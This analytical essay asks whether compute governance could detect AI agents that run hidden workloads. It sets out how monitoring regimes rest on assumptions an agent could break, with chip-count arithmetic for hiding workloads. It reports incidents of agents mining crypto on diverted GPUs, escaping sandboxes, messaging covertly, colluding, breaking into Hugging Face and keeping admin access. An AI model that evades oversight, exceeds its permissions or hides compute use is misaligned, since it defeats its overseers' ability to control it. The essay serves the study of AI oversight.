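# Would compute governance survive AI agents that run and hide their own workloads?

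## What compute governance is and whom it was built to watch

Compute governance is the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. Practitioners try to establish who holds the specialised chips that AI needs, how much work the chips do and, where possible, what kind of work it is. The designs that still shape the field date from 2023 and 2024 and were made with human evaders in mind, such as a company that hides a large project from its regulator or a state that breaks a treaty. AI models now operate computers themselves, and governments treat their hacking skills as a security problem. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order under which US agencies use models' cyber capabilities to decide which ones to examine, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). A model with such skills might rent machines,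 take them over or administer them for their owner, and hide what it ran there.

### Compute, training and thresholds

Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. They count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each typically an addition or multiplication of two numbers. During training, the chips process a very large body of data and repeatedly adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Inference is the use of the finished model to produce an output from an input, without changing the weights.

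A frontier training run ties up tens of thousands of chips for weeks or months, wired together so that they work as one machine. Running a single copy of a finished model, which is called inference, takes "perhaps only a few dozen chips", according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024). Inference nevertheless uses most AI compute in total, because companies run many copies to serve many users. Amazon's cloud business once put inference at 90 per cent of its workload.

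A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which legal duties apply to a model or its developer. The quantity is easy to estimate:

training compute ≈ number of chips × peak speed per chip × share of that speed in use × running time

The best-known threshold is 10^26 operations. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) calculates that a developer would need around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips, running at 34 per cent of their peak speed for 90 days, to reach it. One chip at that speed would take almost 15,000 years.

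Regulators like compute thresholds because they can apply them before anyone has tested the model, and because a high threshold exempts small laboratories. Thresholds rest on the observation that larger training runs have reliably produced more capable models. Developers kept paying for larger runs for that reason, and the compute used to train notable models has doubled about every six months since 2010. Sastry and colleagues concede that training compute is a rough proxy for what a model can do, and that better algorithms achieve the same capability with fewer operations, so any fixed threshold goes out of date. A training threshold also does not cover copying a finished model and running it, however many machines the copies occupy.

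### Four properties of chips

Developers build AI from data, algorithms and compute. Anyone who obtains a dataset or an algorithm can easily copy it. Compute comes from chips, which are physical objects, and Sastry and colleagues argue that four properties make chips a better point of control than data or algorithms.

Large-scale compute is detectable. A cluster of 20,000 H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling, and its building may cover several football fields and needs permits and a large power supply. Some data centres may be harder to find because they are underground or inside other industrial plants. An inspector who finds the building still does not know which models run inside it. Sastry and colleagues point out that the owner would have to monitor the machines and report on them to provide that information.

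Compute is also excludable, meaning that whoever possesses a chip can keep others from using it, as a last resort by unplugging it. The paper comes closest to addressing uninvited users when it says that hackers who get into other people's machines "can easily be expelled once their intrusion is detected", and it adds in a footnote that monitoring energy and compute usage could detect them. Easy expulsion is plausible for a single cluster whose owner can switch it off. Detection is harder, since a skilled intruder would try to make energy and compute usage look normal.

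The third property is that compute is quantifiable. An official can count chips and look up their speed, memory and communication bandwidth, but no one can measure a research team's talent this way. The last property is a concentrated supply chain. A few firms dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication and the production of the lithography machines used to print them. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes roughly 90 per cent of the most advanced chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*. A government that wants to know where the chips go therefore has few factories to watch.

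Sastry and colleagues derive three uses from these properties. Governments can see who is building what, steer compute towards some projects and away from others, and enforce rules by withholding compute. The export controls on chips that the United States imposed on China in October 2022 are the clearest example of withholding.

Most of this concerns the stock of hardware, which an AI agent does not change. If an agent hijacks a thousand chips, the world has no more chips than before and none have crossed a border, so even a perfectly accurate register of chips would stay the same. The hijacking changes the link between each chip and the person who is supposed to answer for it. The proposals for checking what chips do show how much depends on that link.

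### Shavit's inspection scheme

The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes verification as the ability of one party to attest to the actions of another. The outside party that does the checking is the verifier. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), the computer scientist Yonadav Shavit set out one of the first detailed designs for verifying rules on large training runs. The title refers to a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022. Shavit's scheme has four parts and is meant to let a government enforce rules within its borders and let countries check each other's compliance with a treaty, while developers keep their models and data secret.

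The chips log evidence of the weights they hold. From time to time, a chip's firmware, the low-level software that controls it, stores a fingerprint of the weights in the chip's memory. The fingerprint is a short string computed from the weights, and different weights produce a different string. It reveals nothing useful about the model, but it commits the chip's owner to having had those particular weights on that chip at that time.

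The developer then has to explain the evidence using the transcript it keeps of every training run. Each transcript contains the data, settings, code and a series of intermediate versions of the model, in enough detail to show how the logged weights were produced.

An inspector selects a sample of the chips, reads their logs and asks the developer to match each fingerprint to a transcript. The inspector can test a transcript by re-execution, which means rerunning part of the declared training on trusted machines and comparing the results. If a fingerprint matches no transcript, or the rerun gives a different result, that suggests somebody has concealed or misdescribed a run.

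Finally, Shavit adds a directory of chip owners, since a developer could evade all of the above by using chips that inspectors don't know about. The directory starts at the factory and records each sale.

Sampling keeps the cost of such a regime down when violations are large, but small violations are expensive to find. Suppose a forbidden run produces a fraction f of all log entries, the inspector draws n entries at random, and every forbidden entry is recognisable once drawn. The chance of finding at least one is 1 − (1 − f)^n. If the run produces 1 per cent of the entries, 300 draws will find it with a probability of about 95 per cent. If it produces 0.01 per cent, the inspector needs about 30,000 draws for the same probability.

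Shavit's scheme could help detect a hidden agent because it does not depend on the developer's honesty. Weights that nobody can account for would stand out in the logs whether the developer had lied about them or had never known of them. But Shavit designed the scheme to watch companies and states, and left small training runs and copied weights out of scope. It would therefore not cover an agent that copies a finished model onto a few machines and runs it there, since that involves no training.

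### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Most AI developers train on machines they rent from an operator, the company or state that runs the data centre. Heim and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the Sastry paper, propose using operators to help regulate AI, much as governments already require banks to check for laundered money and airlines to check passengers' identities. Cloud companies would take on three jobs in addition to keeping their own premises and networks secure.

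As record keepers, compute providers would retain data that they mostly collect already: who the customer is, what hardware the customer booked and for how many hours, how much power the machines drew and how much traffic passed between them. Governments could use these records to follow how compute use develops, and investigators could use them after an accident to trace a system back to those responsible. The proposal relies on records that "link customers and their usage to real-world actors", and it is deliberately set at the level of the legal entity rather than the individual data centre.

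As verifiers, cloud companies would compare what customers declare with what the hardware shows. Heim and colleagues give the example of a developer who says it used its allotment to train several small models, which no threshold covers, rather than one large model, which it would have to report. Cloud companies normally cannot read a customer's code or data, and their privacy commitments are built around that. Heim and colleagues argue that a company can still determine from the outside what type of work the customer ran, such as large-scale training or inference, and how much compute it used. They warn that the type becomes harder to determine when a customer tries to disguise it, and compare this to money launderers splitting one large payment into many small ones.

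As enforcers, the companies could refuse service, slow a workload down until the paperwork arrives, or cut a customer off. Heim and colleagues list AI systems whose activity is uncontrollable among the cases for intervention, and give the example of a system that behaves like a computer worm. They rate closing an account as "highly feasible", and cloud companies do it routinely. But they judged that a company could not stop a particular model wherever it runs unless it looked directly into customers' code or data. A company can therefore act against a worm-like system if it knows which accounts the system is using, but in 2024 it had no good way to search for the system itself.

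The arrangement is weakest when the cloud company and the AI developer are the same firm or close partners, as is common in frontier AI. Heim and colleagues worry that the two would collude to file false reports, and they recommend outside scrutiny and whistleblower protections.

### Executive Order 14110

For a little over a year, the United States had a version of this. Before then, according to Sastry and colleagues, the government typically learned of an advanced model when its maker announced it publicly. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023 (Federal Register 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences. The companies had to disclose planned and ongoing training, who held the weights and how they protected them, and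 the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for harmful behaviour. They also had to report any tests they had run on the possibility of "self-replication or propagation".

Anyone who acquired a cluster in a single data centre with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, and with fast enough networking, also had to report its location and size. Running at full speed, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in just under twelve days. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules that would make cloud companies report foreign customers who trained large models.

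Both thresholds were high. In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues knew of no public model above the general one and only one model that seemed to exceed the biological one. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions*, 2025). In June 2026 he issued an order asking developers to submit models for review voluntarily, but compute thresholds remain in European law and in the laws of some American states.

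The Biden order's drafters treated the danger of self-replicating models as something for companies to test for. A company would check whether its model tended to replicate itself and report the results to the government. For the machines themselves, cluster owners would report their holdings, and cloud providers would report on their customers.

### When the evader is an AI agent

An AI agent is an AI model that, unlike a chatbot, acts over many steps with tools such as a command line, a browser or a cloud account. For example, an agent asked to speed up a company's software tests might write code, start machines, read the results and try again for hours without anyone watching.

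Scheming means that an AI system covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend while appearing to comply with their wishes. Self-exfiltration means that the system copies its own weights to machines outside its developer's control. In a rogue deployment, AI agents run without the knowledge or permission of the humans responsible for them.

These can occur separately. A rogue deployment may run inside the developer's own data centre, without any weights leaving it. It may also arise without any scheming, for instance when the agent with the software tests starts twenty extra machines, sets copies of itself to work on them and leaves them running after the job is done. To a verifier, both cases look much the same. Each involves a hidden workload, meaning computation that the responsible humans or the verifier do not know about or have been misled about. The cases differ in how hard the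 agent works to hide it.

### Five shared assumptions

Shavit's scheme, the cloud proposal and the Biden order use different mechanisms, but they are based on much the same assumptions about the party being monitored.

Compute governance was designed on the assumption that a legal person answers for each workload. Companies file reports, customers hold accounts, and a directory lists the owners of chips. An agent is none of these, so it will always appear under another name, which may be its employer's, a break-in victim's or an invented one. Identity checks can establish that an account holder exists, but they were not designed to establish whether the account holder is giving the instructions. Heim and colleagues note that customers can already falsify much of the identifying data that cloud companies collect.

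They also assume that this person knows what is running. They are designed to catch a developer who knowingly makes a false declaration. If an agent has deceived the developer, the developer will make a false declaration in good faith, and the threat of an audit will not make it more accurate. Whistleblowers cannot help, because the staff don't know about the deception either. This is less of a problem for schemes that compare declarations with physical evidence than for schemes that rely on reporting, because an honest operator has good reason to help explain a reading that doesn't match the declaration.

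The UN Scientific Advisory Board lists deterrence as one of the main functions of verification. Fines, lost licences and lost access to chips give a firm that wants to stay in business reason to comply. An AI agent has no licence to lose. It may well have reason to avoid being switched off, but if discovery means shutdown in any event, the threat mostly gives it reason to hide better. Penalties on the operator still have some value because they give people a motive to look for hidden workloads, but they help only to the extent that those people can find them.

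Compute governance is deliberately designed around the assumption that dangerous work uses a lot of compute. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale compute to protect privacy, and Heim and colleagues use scale as a first filter that lets a cloud company ignore the vast majority of what its customers run. This is a sound choice for the training of frontier models, but one copy of a finished model can run on a few dozen chips, roughly a thousandth of the 60,000 in the calculation for a threshold-sized training run. Lowering the filter far enough to include those chips would also bring in many universities and ordinary businesses.

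Lastly, the verifier must be able to trust the measuring equipment. Heim and colleagues consider billing data very difficult or impossible for customers to alter, which is probably true for tenants. Shavit relies on firmware that logs accurately. Proposals for hardware-enabled mechanisms, functions built into or attached to a chip that report on its use or limit it, address tampering more fully, but they usually assume the tamperer is the chip's owner or a hostile state. An agent that administers a cluster may have the same passwords and privileges as the human staff who maintain the meters and logs, which puts it in a different position from a tenant or an owner.

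## Placing the agent and sizing its workload

Before examining whether a set of checks would catch a hidden AI agent, an assessor has to establish what the agent controls, whom it has to deceive, and what it is trying to run. The workload matters because a check that is almost certain to expose a frontier training run may have no chance of exposing a spare copy of a finished model.

### Five positions

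| Position | What the agent controls | Whom it deceives | Which assumption fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Tenant renting machines | An account, a means of payment and the software on the rented machines | The cloud company, and often the person whose name is on the account | That a legal person answers for the workload |
| (b) Insider on its developer's cluster | The jobs it can start with the credentials it received for its work | The developer, which then misinforms the verifier in good faith | That the responsible person knows what is running |
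| (c) Administrator of the infrastructure | Schedulers, logs and sometimes the monitoring software | The operator, its tenants and any verifier who relies on the operator's records | That the responsible person knows what is running, and that the verifier can trust the measuring equipment |
| (d) Outsider on stolen or scattered machines | Whatever it has broken into, often a small part of each owner's hardware | The owners of the machines | That a legal person answers for the workload, and that the owner knows what is running |
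| (e) Agent with a willing human operator | Everything the operator can give it, including physical access | The verifier, and the operator's honest colleagues | That the verifier can trust the measuring equipment |

Deterrence fails in the first four positions because no human there has chosen to hide anything. It still works on a willing operator, who has something to lose. In every position, whether dangerous work needs a lot of compute depends on the workload.

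An agent that rents compute as a tenant looks like any other customer. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems that earn enough to pay for their own computing and extend their own operation with no human involved. It treats them as an emerging prospect, since today's agents typically run on compute that a human provides. RepliBench, a set of tests from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), splits self-replication into component abilities, including obtaining model weights, deploying onto new machines and acquiring money or compute. An agent that can't extract its own weights could still rent machines and run an open model, which anyone may download.

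An AI agent already working inside its developer's data centre doesn't have to pay for machines or break into them. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls a rogue deployment there an underrated possibility. A model that does AI development on a computer holding its own weights can set up an unmonitored agent directly on that computer.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which assesses the risks of the company's model Claude Mythos Preview, describes two forms an internal rogue deployment could take. The agent might run a complete copy of itself on its own chips, or it might gain privileged access to the interface that other software already uses to reach the model. A hardware inspector would find very little evidence of privileged access, because the extra requests go to chips that are openly running the same model for everyone else. Anthropic rates its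 broad monitoring of compute use as only a weak safeguard against a rogue deployment. Many employees could come across unexplained chip use in their work, but only a moderate number could notice heavy privileged traffic. Anthropic rates the overall risk from the model's misaligned actions as very low, partly because it found no consistent hidden goals. But it thinks the model might start a rogue deployment just to get around a permission or rate limit while finishing a task.

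Mythos Preview may use computing resources at Anthropic but has no permission to manage access controls, which is roughly the line between an insider and an administrator. Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue in *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* that several agents can cross that line together even when none of them has crossed it alone. They worked by hand through a model in which five agents handle planning, scheduling, cyber defence, identity and continuity of service, and a government has just ordered a dangerous workload to stop. No single agent can undo the order from the starting state, but 10 of the 31 possible groups of agents can. In the smallest such group, the scheduler classifies the workload as critical and creates a standby copy that the stop order doesn't cover. The continuity agent, whose job is to restart critical services, then starts the copy. Each step is within the rules, and the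 official record still shows the stop as in force.

The paper reports no code or experiments, and its agents follow fixed rules, so it shows what an arrangement of permissions allows, not how real agents behave. But in its model, a group of agents can reach the same states as one agent holding all their permissions, so the assessor should combine the permissions of every agent on a cluster before deciding that none of them is an administrator.

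An insider becomes an outsider by copying itself to outside machines (self-exfiltration), and would then have to buy or steal more compute. Anthropic expected the copying to involve several highly suspicious actions, and judged in April 2026 that sustaining such an operation unnoticed was probably near or beyond Mythos Preview's limits. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term rogue replication for a population of agents that sustains itself this way. It argues that once such a population is running, no party has the authority to shut it down on all the machines involved. In incidents during 2026, agents have already reached machines that nobody gave them. Most AI compute probably lies outside the frontier laboratories, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*, so the laboratories that know these models best cannot see most of the places where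 an outsider might run.

A willing human operator restores the situation compute governance was designed for, but also gives the agent a partner who can sign contracts, pass identity checks and open a server cabinet. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Barnett (2026) similarly argues that developers would find it much easier than an outside attacker to extract model weights from secure hardware.

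### Three kinds of workload

The smallest workload is a copy of the agent itself, or of another finished model that it can direct. The model's weights normally have to fit into the chips' combined memory, which sets the minimum number of chips. Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion weights, of which 104 billion are active at each step, according to Nvidia. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB*, a user's deployment report, describes the model running on sixteen Nvidia H200 chips in two servers, with the weights filling about 103 of the 141 gigabytes on each chip. SemiAnalysis, a firm that tracks AI hardware, reports that Moonshot recommends 64 or more chips. That advice is presumably for companies serving many customers, and an agent working for itself could accept slower output from fewer chips.

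A hidden copy of a model like Kimi K3, running on sixteen H200 chips, would take up a tiny part of a large company's fleet. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips for running models. An H200 has more memory than an H100 but about the same arithmetic speed, so the hidden copy would use about 1/30,000 of that capacity.

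Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on new data. An agent might fine-tune a copy to give it new skills, and Redwood Research mentions fine-tuning to remove a stolen model's safety training. Fine-tuning typically takes less than 1 per cent of the compute used in the original training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). For a model that took 10^26 operations to train, that is at most about 10^24 operations.

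The third kind of workload is a large training run to build a new model from scratch. An agent might want one if it can't obtain the weights of a strong model, or if it wants a successor more capable than any model it can copy. The largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 operations, according to Epoch AI.

### The threshold arithmetic

Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission, put the peak speed of an H100 close to 10^15 operations per second in the usual 16-bit number format. Language-model training typically achieves between 20 and 60 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent, one chip working for a year performs

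10^15 × 0.4 × (3.16 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 1.26 × 10^22 operations

and a run of 10^26 operations therefore takes

10^26 ÷ (1.26 × 10^22) ≈ 7,900 chip-years.

Frontier runs usually last two to four months. To finish in 90 days, a developer would need about 32,000 chips running at 40 per cent of peak speed, 64,000 at 20 per cent or 21,000 at 60 per cent. Using 8-bit numbers typically doubles a chip's speed, which would halve these counts. In 2024, Heim and colleagues calculated a figure of 60,000 chips for 90 days, which implies about 2.1 × 10^14 operations per second from each chip, near the slow end of the range.

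The same speed of 4 × 10^14 operations per second gives the sizes of some workloads that an agent might try to hide:

| H100 chips | Running time | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 year | 10^23 |
| 16 | 1 year | 2 × 10^23 |
| 1,000 | 29 days | 10^24 |
| 1,000 | 9.5 months | 10^25 |
| 1,000 | 7.9 years | 10^26 |
| 7,000 | 13.6 months | 10^26 |
| 32,000 | 90 days | 10^26 |

A thousand chips are 1 per cent of a 100,000-chip cluster. Erben and colleagues expect a hardware failure about every 30 minutes in a cluster of that size, so its operators are used to some chips being out of action. An agent that diverted a thousand chips for a month would have enough compute for the largest fine-tuning job described above. It would have to stay hidden for almost eight years to reach 10^26 operations, and by then the chips would be obsolete.

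That second result is reassuring only while clusters stay the same size. The largest known data centre, which serves Anthropic and Amazon at New Carlisle, has the computing power of roughly 700,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI. One per cent of that is the equivalent of 7,000 H100s, which would reach 10^26 FLOP in under fourteen months. If operators judge unexplained use as a proportion of the total, an agent can hide more computing each time a cluster grows. Outsiders are in a worse position to notice. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* puts Google DeepMind's holdings at the end of 2025 between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents, and the width of that range is 1,500 times the thousand diverted chips.

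A thousand chips can also train a substantial model with well under 10^26 operations. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a 688-billion-parameter model built as part of a South Korean government programme. Its developers planned to run the main training on 512 Nvidia B200 chips for about 70 days. A B200 does a little over twice the work of an H100 in the same time. At 40 per cent of peak speed, the planned run would take roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, which a thousand H100s could complete in about 80 days. The agent would also need suitable data and would have to avoid serious mistakes, but it would not need an unusual number of chips.

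Money and access limit the workloads an agent can run from each position. Erben and colleagues estimate that training with 10^25 operations costs about $7 million. At that price, 10^26 operations cost about $70 million and running sixteen chips for a year costs about $140,000, before any rental markup. A tenant with some income could therefore keep a copy running, but a threshold-sized run would require the budget of a substantial company, even if the tenant split the work across providers. An outsider could run copies on small groups of stolen machines. Training across scattered machines is harder because the chips have to exchange large amounts of data, although Barnett notes that frontier companies and smaller groups keep publishing more efficient methods. Hiding 10^26 operations looks plausible mainly for an administrator of a very large cluster, or for an agent whose human operator owns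 one.

### Why rules about training miss a running copy

The European AI Act presumes that a model may pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations in total. Running the finished model doesn't count toward that total. Even if it did, eight chips would take about a century to reach the threshold. Erben and colleagues think inference by a model's later users falls outside the scope of thresholds aimed at developers.

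Erben and colleagues recommend counting the operations used in large-scale additional training together with those used to train the original model. By that count, fine-tuning a stolen frontier model with a modest amount of compute could exceed the threshold, but an inspector looking for large workloads would see only the fine-tuning.

Simply counting inference operations would not help much either. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had the capacity to perform around 10^25 inference operations a day, so a single company could lawfully perform 10^26 every ten days. To find a hidden copy in that volume, the verifier would have to know which model is running, on whose instructions and for what purpose.

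Lowering the threshold would soon give regulators more cases than they could examine. Erben and colleagues cite aggressive projections of hundreds of models above 10^25 FLOP by 2026 and warn that regulators have limited capacity to assess them. They recommend using thresholds to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which would leave small workloads unexamined.

Barnett's proposed regime for restraining AI development would prohibit training above a threshold and gather all clusters above a certain size into monitored data centres. It would permit inference on existing models, on the grounds that none of them is catastrophically dangerous. He also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could substantially help to build a dangerous successor. If such a model already existed, governments would have to monitor inference too, including on small clusters, which he expects may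 prove prohibitively difficult. The case for permitting inference therefore depends on judging accurately what existing models can do, and a model that can conceal its work from its operator may also have misled the people who tested it.

### The argument from scale

Many supporters of compute governance would answer that none of this matters much, because the most worrying systems come from the largest training runs, which nobody can hide. The chips for such a run are conspicuous, and they would otherwise earn money or train someone's next product, so many people have a reason to ask where the capacity went.

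Good statistical evidence supports the premise that scale matters at the frontier. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, relating each model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, to its training compute, release date and developer. Higher training compute explained 80 to 90 per cent of performance at the frontier. Over the period, the compute of the top models rose by a factor of almost 5,000, while algorithmic improvements shared across the field contributed a factor of 7.5. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that training compute for the largest models grows about fivefold a year. An agent confined to a thousand chips would therefore fall further behind the frontier every year.

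Better algorithms may not make up for a shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* discusses experiments that compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer reached the same performance with 6.3 times less compute in very small runs of 10^15 operations, and with 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that if better algorithms help only when combined with more compute, an AI system trying to improve itself on fixed hardware will eventually stall. The paper also acknowledges that such a system might focus on methods suited to small runs, as university laboratories already do to some extent.

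One reply to the argument is that an agent with access to a finished model doesn't need a training run, because the developer has already done the part that is hard to hide. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at around one terabyte in total, about the capacity of an ordinary computer drive. He also considers it an unsolved problem to verify that every copy of a model is gone, since training leaves many copies on many chips. A threshold can limit what an agent trains for itself, but an agent running on a frontier developer's cluster may already be one of the strongest models in the world.

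I find this reply decisive against the claim that scale protects us from hidden agents in general. 

It leaves open how much harm a few copies could do. Anthropic judged that even a successful escape by Mythos Preview would have limited potential for major or irreversible harm, and counted this as a moderate mitigating factor. That judgement covered one model in April 2026, and it becomes less reassuring as models improve.

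Scale may again offer some protection if the agent needs many copies or very long computations. Developers can improve a finished model's performance by letting it work longer on each problem, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* lists this as one way capability can grow without more training compute. Barnett points out that if dangerous levels of performance require a lot of inference, they may be feasible only on large clusters that are already monitored. An agent with sixteen chips has to choose between working on many problems and spending a long time on a few.

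The other reply is that efficiency gains shrink the training run itself. The estimates of how fast this happens differ widely:

- *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) quotes a 2024 estimate, based on 231 language models, that the compute needed for a fixed performance halved every 8.4 months. That is a factor of about 2.7 a year.
- The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6 a year. This matches the margin of error of the 8.4-month estimate, so the two figures are probably not independent.
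- Epoch AI's best guess, which also covers the training that developers add after the main run, is a factor of 10 a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2 to 50.
- MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks only at the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute, and arrives at about 60.

MIRI's figure depends on subjective weights for the different capability levels. Epoch AI warns that fitting lines through a few models in this way can produce absurd results, in one case a rate of 30,000-fold a year. Epoch AI acknowledges that its own estimate is a guess.

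The differences matter a great deal for an assessor. Suppose that a certain capability takes 10^26 operations today and that the requirement falls at a constant rate:

| Fall in required compute per year | Years until 10^24 is enough (1,000 chips for 29 days) | Years until 10^23 is enough (8 chips for a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 6.6 | 10 |
| 3× | 4.2 | 6.3 |
| 10× | 2 | 3 |
| 60× | 1.1 | 1.7 |

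The later years in the table are the least certain. If many improvements work best in large runs, the requirement should fall more slowly as runs get smaller. Below the frontier, however, large reductions have already happened. Mertens and colleagues found that the compute needed for a modest MMLU-Pro score of 15 per cent, after correcting for guesses, fell about 50-fold among major developers, from 10^23.1 to 10^21.4 operations. That would shorten a run on eight H100s from fifteen months to nine days. With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000-fold.

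Better training data explains part of these gains, which favours an agent that already has a strong model. In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI cites an early example, DistilBERT, which kept 97 per cent of its teacher's capabilities with 3 per cent of the original training compute. An agent with access to frontier weights could try to distil a version of itself that fits on fewer chips. Inference is becoming cheaper in any case. *The Price of Progress* (2025) attributes a gain of around threefold a year to better algorithms alone, after removing the effects of cheaper hardware and competition. If the number of chips needed fell at the same rate, a workload that takes sixteen chips now would take five or six a year later.

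Raising thresholds to keep pace with the frontier widens the gap. Erben and colleagues suggest regular increases in line with the four- to fivefold annual growth of training compute, so that regulators can concentrate on the leading models. If the threshold rises fivefold in a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold, a new model that matches the capability of one at today's threshold will need only a fiftieth of the compute set by the new threshold. Erben and colleagues would deal with such models through other rules, including the European Commission's power to designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, but officials can use that power only on a model they know about.

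## What AI agents have done with machines they were not given

By the end of August 2026, several AI developers and one government institute had published accounts of agents that diverted chips, broke into other organisations' systems or gained administrator rights on their developer's own cluster. Agents have therefore acted as insiders, administrators and outsiders, as the previous section uses those terms. The accounts give the first real figures for how long such activity goes unnoticed. Researchers have separately measured how often models can copy themselves onto a machine they have hacked.

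### Chips diverted to mining

A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an agent for programming and other work with software tools. The team trained it by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and is rewarded when it succeeds. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* reports that the agent began mining cryptocurrency without authorisation during training. The agent also opened a hidden connection to a computer outside the cloud. Nobody had asked it to do these things, and its tasks did not require them.

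Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall raised the first alarm by flagging policy violations and traffic typical of cryptocurrency mining, according to Tom's Hardware's *Crafty AI tool caught repurposing its training GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining*. The Block's *Alibaba-linked AI agent hijacked GPUs for unauthorized crypto mining, researchers say* reports that the researchers at first suspected a misconfigured firewall rule or an outside break-in. But the violations recurred across several training runs. When the team compared the alert times with its training records, it found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code.

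ROME is the clearest published case of an agent using AI chips for a hidden workload. The team did not say how many chips the agent diverted or for how long, so nobody can tell whether an account of the cluster's compute would have shown the loss. The agent was discovered through its network traffic. Mining software has to communicate with the outside world to earn anything, and its traffic is easy to recognise. An agent that used the same chips to run a copy of a model, and kept the results inside the cluster, would have produced much less traffic for the firewall to flag.

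### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, found and contained an intrusion into its systems. The intruders were OpenAI agents looking for the answers to ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability that they were taking. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the incident on 21 July, and its later technical report traces the agents' behaviour back to May.

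OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, closed-off environments that blocked or restricted internet access. Many of the agents could reach an internal service that supplied software packages, using the same shared credentials. They used this service to leave messages for each other and later to get out of the sandboxes.

| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What people noticed or did |
|---|---|---|
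| 8–13 May | During training, agents left files on the package service, some of them asking other agents for missing data | OpenAI reconstructed this only after the incident |
| 26 May | Agents had reached the internet through the service | Around this time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and some forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | Agents gained administrator rights over the service | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June. Responders traced it to ExploitGym, and on-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
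| 4–5 July | Heavy activity made the service unavailable | Responders found the compromise on 5 July, took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials |
| 7–9 July | Agents set up a new message board and got out through a different flaw | OpenAI had resumed its hacking tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems | Hugging Face disclosed an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day, as a customer, to ask about its own data |
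| 19–20 July | Agents gained administrator rights over an OpenAI research cluster | An alert on 19 July started an investigation, which linked the agents to Hugging Face on 20 July |

Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI examining what the agents had done, and reported their findings in Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July. Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The agents ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and went from a single machine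 to administrator-level access across several clusters in less than 13 hours.

OpenAI's investigation began almost ten weeks after the first agent left a note asking for help, and 22 days after the alert of 27 June. The monitoring tool had worked, and by the end of June responders knew that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network, but they let the test continue. Because it was a hacking test, alerts about hacking were easy to explain away. Even after the compromise of 5 July, those in charge of incident response did not realise how significant the messages were. OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have prompted a faster response.

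A verifier who checked only what the chips were running would have learned little. The agents ran on chips that OpenAI had assigned to them for a test it had started, so the verifier would have seen inference, as declared. On Hugging Face's servers, the agents read data, collected credentials and passed on commands, none of which takes much computing power. OpenAI does not report that they ran models there.

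The events of 19 July matter more for an assessor worried about an agent that administers its own cluster. Agents running a different internal model found key material that earlier agents had left behind and used it to restore administrator access to the package service, without needing a program that had kept running in the meantime. During the clean-up, OpenAI's staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. Access had therefore outlasted the runs that obtained it, and an operator who stops a suspicious job may not have removed the keys or accounts it left behind.

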